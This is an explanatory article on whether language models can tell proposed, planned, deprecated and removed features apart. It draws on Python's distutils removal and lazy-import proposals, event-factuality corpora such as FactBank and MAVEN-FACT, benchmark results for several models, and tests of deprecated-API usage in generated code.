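# Can language models tell proposed, planned, deprecated and shipped things apart?

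## What it means for something to be proposed, planned, deprecated or shipped

Large language models learn from text, and much of it describes things that do not exist. Programmers write feature requests, companies publish roadmaps, and committees keep proposals they rejected. Other texts describe things that used to exist: functions that a later version dropped, court rulings that a higher court overturned, papers that a journal retracted. A thing's *reality status* is whether it is proposed, planned, rejected, in force, deprecated or removed at a given date. People can usually tell it easily from a word like "will" or the date on a page, but it is less clear that language models can.

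Software is the easiest place to see the statuses, because software projects write them down.

### One module, from use to removal

The programming language Python comes with a standard library, a set of modules (files of ready-made code). For many years one of these was distutils, which packaged and installed Python programs. It was in decline long before anyone formally proposed removing it. Since at least 2014, its documentation had described it as being phased out, and Python's usual installer was already replacing it with setuptools, a separate package that contained a complete copy of the distutils code.

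Dower (2020) proposed removing distutils from Python in *PEP 632*, filed on 3 September 2020. A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is a document proposing a change to the language. Under this one, Python 3.10 and 3.11 would keep distutils but warn anyone who imported it, and Python 3.12 would not include it.

The removal of distutils was only a proposal for four and a half months. It became a plan on 21 January 2021, when *The SC is accepting PEP 632* (Cannon, 2021) announced that Python's elected Steering Council had accepted it. Dower's reply listed the next steps, which were hedged, as plans often are. The code would "eventually" move to another folder, unless somebody reworked the build system first. Eight days later, *Add deprecation warning and docs for distutils (PEP 632)* (Dower, 2021) added the warning to Python's source code. Distutils was now *deprecated*. Something deprecated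 is still present and working, but its use is discouraged and it is usually due for removal.

Python 3.12.0 removed distutils. Wouters (2023) announced the release on 2 October 2023 in *Python 3.12.0 (final) now available*. The *distutils* entry in Python's current manual records little more than the module's deprecation in 3.10, its last inclusion in 3.11 and its removal in 3.12.

A claim that something has been removed has to be specific about what was removed and from where. Distutils is no longer in the standard library in Python 3.12, but Python Insider's *Python 3.12.0 (final) now available* (2023) notes that setuptools continues to provide a module called distutils. A program that imports distutils can therefore still run on Python 3.12 if setuptools is installed.

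### The labels in use

Python's labels for proposals are a good starting point because they are already defined. *PEP 1* (Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues, 2000), which gives the guidelines for the process of proposing changes to Python, allows a proposal nine statuses.

| Status | What it means | Does the thing described exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Under discussion, and the author may still rewrite it | No, except perhaps as a prototype |
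| Deferred | Nobody is making progress; an editor can return it to Draft | No |
| Rejected | The decision went against it | Normally no |
| Withdrawn | The author gave up on it or prefers a competing proposal | Normally no |
| Accepted | The decision went in its favour, but the code is unfinished | Not yet |
| Provisional | Accepted for inclusion while users try out the design | Often yes, but it may still go |
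| Final | The code is complete and part of the main source code | Yes, though perhaps not yet in a release |
| Superseded | A later document has replaced it | Obsolete |
| Active | A guideline or process document that never reaches completion | In force |

Proposals can move between these statuses. An Accepted proposal can still be Rejected or Withdrawn if implementing it exposes a fundamental flaw, provided that no release has included it yet. A Provisional one can be Rejected or Withdrawn even after release. These exceptions are why the table has "normally" in two rows.

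The labels describe proposals, so a reader has to infer from them the state of the thing proposed. PEP 632 proposed removing distutils from the standard library and is Final, so distutils is no longer there. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new kind of import statement and is also Final, so that statement now exists. No label marks a feature that shipped and was later removed. That information is in Python's manual and release notes.

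A feature can be called deprecated whether or not there is a plan to remove it. Python 3.15 deprecates a module called profile, which is scheduled for removal in version 3.17, so programmers who use it have a deadline (Python, 2026). The same release notes list a family of functions as "soft deprecated", with no plan to remove them.

Companies use looser labels. Unity's *Improved Large Language Models Features* (2025) is an entry on the public roadmap of Unity, which makes a widely used video game engine. The entry is dated 2 April 2025 and labelled "Planned". It concerns a tool called Muse Behavior, which is meant to let developers describe in ordinary language how a character should act and get working code back. In a disclaimer above the description, Unity declines to commit to delivering any functionality and warns customers against basing purchases on the page. An accepted PEP and a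 roadmap entry are both plans, but the PEP justifies much more confidence, because the body that decides has approved it and it usually has a version number, while Unity has reserved the right to drop what is on its roadmap.

### Three ways to get it wrong

A claim's status holds as of a particular date and can change while the words stay the same. In PEP 632, Dower wrote, "There is not yet a reference implementation for the removal of distutils". That was true in September 2020 but false by October 2023, when Python 3.12 was released without distutils. The file was last modified eight days after that release, and the sentence is still there. Leaving it there follows the rules set out by Warsaw and colleagues, under which a PEP becomes a historical document once the decision is made, and current facts belong in the manual.

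Plans also go out of date. On 2 October 2026, van Kemenade (2026) postponed that week's planned release of Python 3.15 in *Python 3.15.0 candidate 3 is here!* because of last-minute problems with one of its new features. van Kemenade (2026) announced the release on 9 October in *Python 3.15.0 (final) is here!*. Anyone who had taken the old schedule as fact would have wrongly believed for several days that Python 3.15 had been released.

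The history of the feature that caused the delay also illustrates the possible errors. When a Python program imports a module, Python normally loads it at once. A *lazy import* delays the loading until the program first uses the module, which helps large programs start faster. Méndez Bravo and Meyer (2022), in *PEP 690*, proposed lazy imports for Python 3.12, with an option, `-L`, to switch them on for a whole program. The Python Steering Council (2022) rejected *PEP 690*, as Edge (2022) reported on 13 December 2022. The council agreed that faster starts were desirable, but feared a split between projects that relied on code running at import time and projects that forbade it, which would force everybody to test both ways. On 2 October 2025, Galindo Salgado and colleagues, again including Méndez Bravo, submitted a more modest design in which the programmer marks individual imports with the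 word `lazy`. It was accepted on 3 November and shipped in Python 3.15 in October 2026.

A *premature claim* treats something proposed or planned as if it already existed. An example is telling a programmer to start Python 3.12 with `-L` to get lazy imports. A proposal named that version and option, but the council rejected the proposal. The claim did not come true later either, because the lazy imports in Python 3.15 use different switches. It would also have been premature to tell a user of Python 3.11 that distutils was gone, because its removal was still only planned.

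An *outdated claim* treats something removed, withdrawn or replaced as current. An example is advising a user of Python 3.13 to import distutils from the standard library. The same advice was correct for Python 3.9 and still works on 3.11, so whether a claim is outdated depends on the user's version as well as the date.

An *outdated denial* is a claim that something hasn't shipped or happened, made after it has. "Python has no syntax for lazy imports" was correct until 9 October 2026 and has been wrong since. Someone can make this error because they correctly remember that the council rejected lazy imports in 2022 but don't know that the feature was added later.

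### How a language model acquires its information

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually came next. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training tries to make this sum small:

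−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is a penalty that is larger when the model gave the actual token a lower probability, given the tokens before it. Nothing in the sum refers to the world outside the text, so the model is trained to predict sentences about `-L` in a rejected proposal in the same way as sentences about `lazy` in the current manual. A status marker (the words, label or record that give a claim's reality status) can help with the prediction if it appears earlier in the same stretch of text. This doesn't guarantee that the model's weights will store the content together with its status. Researchers have tested whether they do by training models on documents labelled false.

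*Finetuning* is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen set of material. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions, typically by training on example conversations or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. It can also teach the model new facts.

A trained model can answer a question *closed-book*, using only what training left in its weights, or *in-context*, with the relevant document included in the prompt, the text given to the model along with the question. Many assistants get the document through *retrieval*, in which a search system finds passages that seem relevant and inserts them into the prompt. A model can succeed at one kind of answering and fail at the other. For example, it might read the word "Rejected" correctly when PEP 690 is in the prompt, but recommend `-L` from memory when it isn't.

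Closed-book answers are also limited by a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model whose data ends in mid-2025 has seen the rejection of PEP 690 but nothing about PEP 810, so it would naturally deny that Python has lazy imports, which is wrong by late 2026. A model whose data runs to early 2026 could have learned that PEP 810 was accepted for Python 3.15. The best it can do is report the plan and its date, and suggest checking whether the release has happened.

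The training cutoff excuses some errors but not others, which matters when interpreting tests. A closed-book model can't report a release that came after its training data ended, though it can still mention its cutoff date. Recommending `-L` is harder to excuse in a model trained on text from 2023 or later, because the rejection was public by then. Models can make outdated claims whether a removal came before or after the cutoff. If it came after, the model never had the information. If it came before, the training data probably included the notice, but among years of tutorials and old code that use the removed feature without comment. Tests that count how often models write deprecated function calls deal with removals or deprecations that came before the cutoff.

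### Where the marker sits

Documents give status in several places, and some survive copying much better than others. The verb survives best. Dower wrote in PEP 632 that code importing distutils "will no longer work" from Python 3.12. Anyone who copies the whole sentence also copies the future tense and the version number. The tense eventually becomes outdated, but it still shows that the writer was describing the future.

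A status marker can also appear in a neighbouring sentence. Unity's roadmap entry introduces its feature with the words "Once implemented", but the next sentence is in the present tense: "developers can describe desired behaviors or actions in natural language". The condition still applies, but someone who reads only the second sentence could take it for a description of a working product.

A banner, meaning a label or notice at the top of a page, can also give the status of everything below it. PEP 690 depends almost entirely on its banner. The header gives the status as "Rejected", though it still lists Python 3.12 as the target version. The specification starts close to a thousand words further down, and apart from an occasional "proposes" it could pass for a user manual. Méndez Bravo and Meyer explain how to switch on lazy imports and which imports stay exempt, and they work through a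 small example that shows the output the programmer will see and when a ten-second delay will occur. The guidelines ask for this detail because other people have to be able to build from a specification, but the more useful it is for that purpose, the more it resembles documentation of an existing feature.

Dower's deprecation notice for distutils was also a banner, placed above the existing description, which still began by saying, in the present tense, that the package "provides support for building and installing additional modules". Both statements were true at the time. Once Python 3.12 was out, a copy of the description without the notice was wrong for anyone on the new version.

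Banners get lost because people and programs rarely use a whole page. Someone answering a question on a forum might quote the paragraph that explains an option and omit the header. Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, and fetch whichever passage best matches the question. For a question about how to turn on lazy imports, the best match in PEP 690 is the paragraph about `-L`, and the word "Rejected" is in another passage that matches poorly. Developers can fix this by attaching the header to every passage, if they think of it and their software hasn't discarded the header. Pretraining has a similar problem because developers divide text into sequences of limited length, and a long document's header and specification can end up in different sequences.

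A status marker is easiest to miss when it exists only in another document. Dower's sentence about the missing reference implementation and the text around it give no sign that the removal has since happened. To find out, a reader needs a reason to check the release notes for Python 3.12 or the manual. Excerpting the page more carefully would not help, because the page never contained that information.

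Python's developers ran into this difficulty with human readers. In *History of “dead batteries”*, a thread on the project's discussion forum, people described looking up the documentation for cgi, a module last included in Python 3.12. The old address first gave a "page not found" error and later sent visitors to the documentation's front page with no explanation. One participant suggested sending people to the last manual that had covered the module. Another, an experienced programmer, replied that they would not notice the version number displayed on an old page and would be left wondering why `import cgi` failed.

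They decided to put the marker where people would look for the removed module. Python's *Dead Batteries Docs* (2024) describes the result, in which each removed module has a page at its original address explaining why it was removed. Batchelder (2024), in *Docs*, restored the distutils page in this form on 13 November 2024, more than thirteen months after Python 3.12 shipped without the module. Visitors to the new page can see that distutils was removed, but older copies of the manual still describe it in the present tense.

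## Annotated text: marking whether an event happened, and how well models read the marks

When someone copies a passage out of a roadmap or a rejected proposal, they usually keep the verbs even if they leave out the status banner. Linguists were studying verbs such as "plans", "will" and "refused" long before language models existed. Some of them built corpora (collections of annotated text) by having people mark whether the writer of each sentence presents each event as real. Researchers can test a language model by giving it a sentence from such a corpus, asking for the marks and comparing its answers with the human ones.

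Most of these corpora record *event factuality*, which is how far a text commits its author, or someone it quotes, to an event having happened. This differs from reality status, because a text can commit its author to something false or out of date. But a model has to read event factuality correctly to work out the status of anything from prose.

### FactBank's scale

The most widely used corpus is FactBank, which Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008) introduced in *From structure to interpretation*. It contains 208 documents and 8,837 events. Most of the documents come from TimeBank, an older corpus of news stories with events and times already marked.

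A FactBank value combines certainty and polarity. Certainty is certain (CT), probable (PR), possible (PS) or unknown (U). Polarity is a plus sign if the event happens, a minus sign if it doesn't, and a "u" if the text leaves that open. CT+ means the event certainly happens, PS− means it possibly doesn't happen, and Uu means nobody has committed either way. A rarer value, CTu, means someone knows the answer but the answer isn't in the text, as in "the company knows whether offline mode will ship".

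Annotators attach each value to a source, because sources in the same sentence can disagree. In Saurí and Pustejovsky's example, the newspaper Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was fine in Russia's economy. Everything was fine according to the leaders (CT+) but not according to Izvestiya (CT−), and the reporter who wrote the sentence took no position (Uu).

To choose between values, annotators try to continue the sentence. The tests are in Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, and they work on sentences about software too:

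- "The company plans to add offline mode" can continue with "and it did so in May" or with "but it never did". Both sound normal, so the adding is Uu.
- "The company may add offline mode" can continue with "but it probably won't". That makes it PS+.
- "The company will probably add offline mode" can continue with "but it might not", though not with "but it probably won't". That makes it PR+.
- "The company added offline mode" can't continue with "but possibly it didn't". That makes it CT+.

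### One sentence worked through

The sentence "The company said it plans to add offline mode" contains three events, and Saurí's rules give them these values.

| Event | According to the author | According to the company, as the author reports it |
|---|---|---|
| said | CT+ | (not applicable) |
| plans | Uu | CT+ |
| add | Uu | Uu |

The author vouches only that the company said it has such a plan, not that the plan exists. The company vouches for having the plan but not for the feature, because the feature is only planned. In Saurí's scheme, an event that somebody plans, promises, orders or wishes for is *prospective*, and a prospective event gets Uu even from the person planning it.

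Small changes in wording can change who is committed to an event and how strongly. If the company said it *will* add offline mode, the company's value for that event rises from Uu to CT+. Saurí treats "AT&T said it would double its assets" the same way. If the reporter drops the attribution and writes "The company will add offline mode", the reporter is committed as well. An extra layer of reporting has the opposite effect. If an article says "A technology site reported that the company said it will add offline mode", the only CT+ belongs to the company as the site describes it, and both the site and the article's author are uncommitted. A model that reads this article and answers "offline mode is coming" has removed two layers of attribution.

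FactBank's values distinguish "planned" from "rejected", at least in simple sentences, because a planned event gets Uu and a refused one gets CT−. Saurí and Pustejovsky illustrate the difference with two headlines that differ only in whether Uzbekistan took a "decision" to shut down an American military base or issued a "refusal" to do it.

The scale is much less helpful with some other distinctions. CT+ covers both events that have happened and events that the source is sure will happen, so "added" and "will add" get the same value despite their different tenses. A model could therefore score perfectly on FactBank's values and still not distinguish a shipped feature from a confidently announced one, and confusing the two leads to premature claims. Uu is also very broad. Saurí lists "propose", "decide", "plan" and "order" together as words that create prospective events. The removal of distutils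 would have been Uu both when Dower proposed it and after the Steering Council had decided on it. The values also apply only to events, not to products. In "The company removed offline mode", the removal gets CT+, but the feature that is now gone gets no value.

Finding the right value also requires looking beyond the nearest verb. In *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, Saurí and Pustejovsky compare three sentences about airline passengers carrying duty-free drinks in their hand luggage. In all three, "carry" depends directly on "allow". If European countries "will continue to allow" it, the carrying is a fact. If they "will continue to refuse to allow" it, it isn't, and if they "may refuse to allow" it, it is uncertain. Their program, De Facto, used rules to work through these layers of verbs. It scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, depending on how much weight the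 scoring gave to rare values.

### How well people agree, and what they were told to ignore

A test is only as good as the agreement between the people who made its answer key. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Saurí and Pustejovsky measured a kappa of 0.82 for FactBank's values on 30% of the corpus. An earlier project that sorted statements into five levels of certainty reached only 0.15, then 0.41 after its organisers tightened the instructions. Saurí and Pustejovsky examined a sample of their disagreements and found that about two thirds came from ambiguous sentences, often because it was unclear how much of the sentence a phrase like "according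 to an investigator" covered.

The annotators reached this level partly because the guidelines narrowed their job. Saurí told them to treat every source as equally reliable and to judge each sentence on its own, without using world knowledge or the rest of the article. One of her examples, from near the end of a story about the Gulf crisis, reads "Iraq said it invaded Kuwait because of disputes over oil and money". The article has already made clear that the invasion happened, but the correct value for the author is still Uu.

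This is a sensible rule for studying grammar, but it excludes most of the ways documents indicate status. An annotator following it would have to ignore the word "Rejected" at the top of PEP 690, and couldn't use Unity's "Once implemented" to interpret the sentence after it. High scores on FactBank are therefore evidence that a model can judge status from the verb, but not that it can apply a notice at the top of a page to the text below or find the decisive line in a long court opinion.

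The labels also don't record what is true. Saurí and Pustejovsky point out that they record what the informant wants the reader to believe, not what the informant privately believes. Dower's sentence about the missing reference implementation would still get CT− today, even though it is outdated.

### Coarser and finer labels

Other corpora, built for *event extraction* (listing the events in a text), often have only three labels, named after the linguists' distinction between *realis* (presented as actual) and *irrealis* (presented as wished, planned, possible or hypothetical). For a 2015 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, annotators marked an event as *actual* if it had happened at a particular time, as *generic* if the text was about such events in general ("companies add features"), and otherwise as *other*. The table applies these labels and FactBank's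 to one event, the adding of offline mode, with the author as source.

| Sentence | FactBank value | Three-way label |
|---|---|---|
| The company added offline mode | CT+ | Actual |
| The company will add offline mode | CT+ | Other |
| The company will probably add offline mode | PR+ | Other |
| The company may add offline mode | PS+ | Other |
| The company plans to add offline mode | Uu | Other |
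| The company refused to add offline mode | CT− | Other |

The three-way label handles the first two rows better than FactBank does because it separates what has happened from what somebody says will happen. That is the important distinction for someone who only wants to know whether a feature exists. But everything else goes into "other", so a planned feature and a rejected one get the same label.

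In one experiment, ordinary readers judged FactBank sentences instead of trained annotators. After a short training session, 177 people recruited online judged whether 642 events did or would happen, with ten judgments for each event. Unlike the trained annotators, they let their knowledge of the world and the apparent trustworthiness of the speaker affect their answers, so many of them could treat an event that the official labels left open as a fact. The spread of the ten judgments also shows how ambiguous a sentence is. This approach is probably closer to how people read product announcements. When a large company says that a feature will arrive next month, most readers assume that it will. It would be odd to call that a misreading, but it would be a mistake to assume that the feature has already arrived.

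None of these schemes separates a plan from a wish. *Modality* detection is meant to do this. Modality is the expression of possibility, necessity, obligation, intention or desire. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (Pyatkin, Sadde and colleagues, 2021) divides detection into three tasks: finding the word that gives an event its modality, finding the event, and classifying the modality. Its scheme has two main branches. *Priority* covers events that somebody ranks as good or required because of a rule ("must"), a desire ("want") or a plan ("aim"). *Plausibility* covers judgments of how likely or feasible an event is, given what somebody knows, how the world works or what a person is able to do. The word that expresses modality can be any part of speech, so "a plan to reduce costs" counts just as much as "we should reduce costs".

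Applied to software, this would separate a feature request ("users want offline mode") from a roadmap entry ("we plan to add offline mode"). FactBank labels both Uu. But it wouldn't show whether the plan was later dropped. In "The company dropped its plan to add offline mode", "plan" still modifies "add", so the modality is still labeled as a plan. Pyatkin and colleagues state that modality and factuality are separate dimensions. An annotator would need both modality and factuality labels to sort features into requested, planned and rejected, plus the tense to identify those that had shipped.

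People also find the finer distinctions hard. Pyatkin and colleagues used an existing corpus of news articles whose annotators had an agreement of 0.89 when choosing between priority and plausibility, but only 0.49 on the finest set of categories (measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa). Pyatkin and colleagues simplified those categories for their own scheme, but the low figure suggests that a sentence alone doesn't always show whether something is planned, wanted or required. For example, "We need offline mode by May" could mean any of the three.

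### MAVEN-FACT

FactBank is small by current standards. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labelled 112,276 events in 4,480 documents, making it the largest corpus of event factuality when it was published. It builds on MAVEN, a collection of Wikipedia articles already annotated for event types, participants, times, and relations such as cause. It uses five of FactBank's labels and only one source, the text itself.

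| Label | Meaning | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT+ | Fact | 105,209 | 93.7% |
| PS+ | Possible | 3,874 | 3.5% |
| CT− | Did not happen | 2,330 | 2.1% |
| PS− | Possibly did not happen | 540 | 0.5% |
| Uu | The text doesn't settle it | 323 | 0.3% |

For the training portion, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 first sorted events into facts and non-facts, using instructions that set a very high bar for calling anything a fact. In a trial on 500 events, it correctly identified over 97% of the non-facts. Li and colleagues accepted its labels for the 16,950 events it called facts, and people labelled the other 56,989, as well as all the events in the portions reserved for testing. The main saving was about $2,500.

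Two groups of annotators labelled the same 100 documents and agreed on 96.1% of events. Nearly every event is labelled a fact, so two groups assigning labels at random in the proportions above would agree 88% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.68, which is decent but below FactBank's 0.82.

To grade the models, Li and colleagues used the F1 score. For each label, *precision* is the share of the model's uses of it that were right, *recall* is the share of the true cases that the model found, and F1 combines the two:

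F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so the 323 unclear events count as much as the 105,209 facts. The first five models in the table are older and smaller, and Li and colleagues finetuned them on the training portion. The other four are general language models given only five worked examples in the prompt, one for each label. All figures are percentages.

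| Model | CT+ | CT− | PS+ | PS− | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+CLS | 96.3 | 59.6 | 45.0 | 27.5 | 46.1 | |
| RoBERTa+CLS | 96.3 | 57.8 | 42.0 | 26.9 | 45.4 | |
| DMBERT | 96.3 | 60.0 | 46.8 | 30.7 | 47.6 | |
| DMRoBERTa | 96.3 | 61.3 | 44.4 | 31.6 | 47.1 | |
| GenEFD | 96.4 | 59.6 | 47.3 | 22.2 | 45.1 | |
| GPT-4 | 94.4 | 43.2 | 49.8 | 13.8 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
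| Mistral 7B | 86.2 | 16.9 | 21.2 | 5.8 | 27.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.7 | 14.3 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 17.9 | 15.1 |

On the fifth label, Uu, every model scored below 10.

The finetuned models were excellent at recognising facts and poor at everything else. DMBERT, which had the best average, found only 37.5% of the events that the text presented as possible. It must have labelled most of the others as facts, because it hardly used the remaining labels. This amounts to claiming prematurely that those events had happened. GPT-4 found 56% of the possible events and had the highest F1 of any model on that label.

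GPT-3.5 made the opposite error, recognising only 53% of the facts, and only 28% when it reasoned step by step. When it labelled an event as not having happened, it was wrong more than 96% of the time. Li and colleagues write that step-by-step reasoning significantly improves the language models, but in their results it helped GPT-4 and Llama 3 and hurt the other two.

I don't think the gap between GPT-4 and the finetuned models shows a difference in understanding, because the finetuned models were trained on about 74,000 labelled events, while GPT-4 had to infer the conventions from five randomly chosen examples. The averages also depend heavily on rare labels. Li and colleagues tested the language models on a sample of 2,000 events, and recall for PS− moves in steps of about six points, which suggests that the sample contained around 17 PS− events.

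Li and colleagues also asked models to point to the status markers that justified a label, such as "might" or "claims". DMRoBERTa scored 45.4 and GPT-4 scored 19.5. In 38% of GPT-4's errors on this task, it gave the right label but picked the wrong words. Some of these errors may reflect convention, since people can reasonably disagree about whether the marker in a phrase is one word or three. Still, a correct label from GPT-4 was weak evidence that it could show a user where in the text the label came from.

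Li and colleagues also expected information about an event's participants and time to help, reasoning that an event with a start time must have happened. It helped the finetuned models a little, raising DMRoBERTa from 47.1 to 49.3, but GPT-4 dropped from 40.2 to 37.6. The reasoning holds only because an encyclopedia mostly gives dates for things in the past, whereas the dated items on a roadmap haven't happened yet. A model that learned this shortcut from Wikipedia would be wrong about the texts that matter most for reality status, and neither MAVEN-FACT nor FactBank has enough product or policy documents to reveal the error.

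### Adding the label to the prompt

If models misread an event's status, one remedy is to state it for them. Li and colleagues tried this on questions they had designed to cause *hallucination* (incorrect information in a model's output). In each of 800 documents from the test set, they picked the non-factual event with the most connections to other events. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions about these events, and three experts checked them and kept 450.

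One document is about a 2014 bus bombing in the Philippines. It reports claims that the bus company had received threats for refusing to pay protection money, and that the militant group denied everything. The question is whether the bombing occurred because the company refused to pay. The expected answer is no, because the text reports this only as a claim.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
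|---|---|---|
| Document only | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| Document and labels predicted by DMRoBERTa | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| Document and the correct labels | 88.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-4 gained 11 points from the labels of a much smaller model, even though that model was often wrong. Part of the gain may be an artefact of the questions. Each is built around an event that the text doesn't present as fact, so labelling the event that way can come close to giving the answer away. The benefit would surely be smaller for ordinary questions, most of which concern things that did happen. Still, the result supports attaching a document's status to each retrieved passage.

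### Newer models on FactBank

By early 2025 the language models had caught up with the finetuned ones. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested seven of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The models got a long prompt that explained FactBank's rules but no worked examples. In one version of the test, the model had to find the events, sources and values by itself. In the other, a small finetuned program found the events first.

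With that help, o1 reached an F1 of 78.9 on the values that belong to the author, against 76.6 for the best earlier finetuned model. R1 had the best overall score, 72.0 against 69.5. These are single runs on 280 sentences, so the differences between the top models mean little. But the scores suggest that much of GPT-4's trouble with MAVEN-FACT came from not knowing the rules.

Scores for quoted sources were far worse, and the best was R1's 25.3. An answer counted only if the event, the source and the value were all correct, and most of R1's errors on this part did not come from confusing plans with facts. Of 326 errors, 123 were about who the source was, and some of those were trivial, such as writing the company's name where FactBank has "it". Murzaku and Rambow had already added a step to convert names into FactBank's format, but even when they used the correct answers for the conversion,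 R1 reached only 27.1.

Fifty of the errors, though, are directly relevant because R1 found the right event and source but called the event true or probable when the correct value was "unknown". Murzaku and Rambow trace these errors to events that hadn't happened yet, as in "Mary offered to buy an apple", where nobody has said that she bought one. Their prompt told R1 to label future events as unknown unless the text gives a probability, but R1 still treated some offers and plans as true or probable. This rule is cruder than Saurí's, which makes an exception for a plain "will", but following either would have avoided these errors.

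Murzaku and Rambow repeated the test on an Italian corpus, ModaFact, with similar results. R1 scored 63.6 when another program supplied the events, just short of the best finetuned model's 64.4, but only 38.6 when it also had to find the events. So models may have more difficulty identifying events than judging whether they happened. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, and I expect current ones to do better, particularly at identifying events. I am less sure that they have stopped reading offers as completed purchases.

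### Belief, knowledge and fact

KaBLE, a benchmark that Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published in 2025, also tests whether models can keep track of who vouches for what. They put its 13,000 questions to 24 models. Many of the questions pair a statement with a verb such as "believe" or "know". In the simplest kind, a user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the statement is true.

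GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user's mistake instead of answering the question. They did much better when a third person held the false belief. Newer models averaged 95% in that case, compared with 62.6% when the user held it.

The logic is the same in both cases, so a model that gets "James believes" right and "I believe" wrong can evidently represent a belief as separate from the facts. One plausible explanation for the error is that developers train assistants to correct users, and the model does so here. The error is worrying for reality status because what the model had learned about the world overrode what the prompt stated. The same could happen when a model reads a document announcing a removal it has never heard of. KaBLE doesn't test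 that, since its statements are only true or false, and none is planned or out of date.

### Recognising fiction and answering anyway

Every test so far includes a direct question about status, but users rarely ask one. They ask how a feature works, and the model has to detect, without being asked, that the feature doesn't exist.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, came close to testing this. They had 13 models invent multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, in 17 subjects from physics to law. Half the time, the model wrote a question directly. The rest of the time, it first wrote a textbook paragraph about its made-up concept and based the question on that. They told it to write as if the concept were real. This produced 8,840 questions, each with four options and a "correct" answer chosen by the inventing model. Other models answered the questions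 without seeing the paragraphs.

The questions had no rational answer, and refusing would have been the best response. Most models answered most of the time, and they agreed with one another far more than chance would predict. They picked the "correct" option in 54% of the questions that models wrote directly and in 86% of those based on a paragraph, where guessing would give 25%. Claude 3 Opus, among the most cautious models, answered 44% of the direct questions but 87% of the paragraph-based ones, so the extra detail from writing a paragraph first made even this model much more likely to answer. Zhou and colleagues tried 340 of the questions themselves and did worse than every model.

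Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the models could tell that the material was invented. In one test, they added a fifth option stating that the concept doesn't exist. In another, they showed a model the invented paragraph and asked whether it described a real concept. On average, models recognised the paragraphs as fictional considerably more often than they chose the fifth option for questions based on them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can often identify fiction when asked directly, but often fail to use that ability when answering questions.

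The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model got a full paragraph in one test and only a short question in the other, and a paragraph contains more clues. The answering prompt also allowed only a letter as a reply, which discourages objections. A cleaner experiment would use the same text both times, once with a question about whether the thing exists and once with a question about how to use it. For example, it could give two copies of a model the specification in PEP 690 without its banner, then ask one whether Python has the `-L` option and the other how to switch on lazy imports.

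## Tests against real software: deprecated, removed and newly added functions

Requests for code show whether models consider a function's status when nobody mentions it. Programmers describe what the program should do and expect the model to choose functions that work in their version of the software.

Software also provides an unusually reliable way to check a model's answers. Most programs rely on libraries of code that other people maintain. A library's *API*, or application programming interface, is the set of functions it offers to other programs. Release notes record the version in which the maintainers added, changed, deprecated or removed each function. Researchers can install any of those versions and use it to run code that a model wrote, instead of inferring a function's status from the wording of a sentence.

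### One function, four programmers

Suppose a charting library has a function called `draw_line`. Version 1 includes it, version 2 deprecates it and adds a replacement called `line`, and version 3 removes it. Four programmers ask a model how to draw a line.

| Programmer's situation | `draw_line` | `line` | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has version 1 | Works | Fails, because it doesn't exist yet | `draw_line` |
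| Has version 2 | Works, perhaps with a warning | Works | `line`, though `draw_line` will do for now |
| Has version 3 | Fails | Works | `line` |
| Publishes code for people on all three | Works for some | Works for some | Code that checks the version and calls whichever function exists |

Recommending `draw_line` is right on version 1, poor advice on version 2 and an outdated claim on version 3. Always recommending `line` isn't safe either, because it is a premature claim on version 1. If the programmer doesn't mention a version, a good answer gives `line` and adds that it needs version 2 or later.

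Android developers routinely face the problem in the last row because their apps have to run on phones with different versions of the system. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) builds on a prompt that contains a deprecated function, its replacement, the version that deprecated it, and a request for an update that still works across Android versions.

Many tests count every deprecated call as an error. The row for version 2 supports the objection that this is too strict, since the call still works there. The deprecation matters to someone writing code that must keep working after the next upgrade, but not to someone writing a script to use once.

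How much this objection matters depends on how long deprecated functions last. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, traced 830 functions, classes and methods whose maintainers had announced a replacement. They ran the original calls in successive releases and found that 68.6% still worked after the announcement. The others apparently had no grace period, so a deprecation notice in a change log doesn't prove that the old call still works. By August 2025, 753 of the 830 had lost their original definition, their working call or both.

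A function's definition isn't always removed in the same version that calls to it stop working. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, dropped one function's definition in version 1.8.0, but compatibility code kept the call working. In Gensim, a library for analysing text, calls to one function stopped working in version 1.0.0, although its definition stayed in the source code until 4.0.0. Running the call is therefore a better test of removal than searching the source code for the function.

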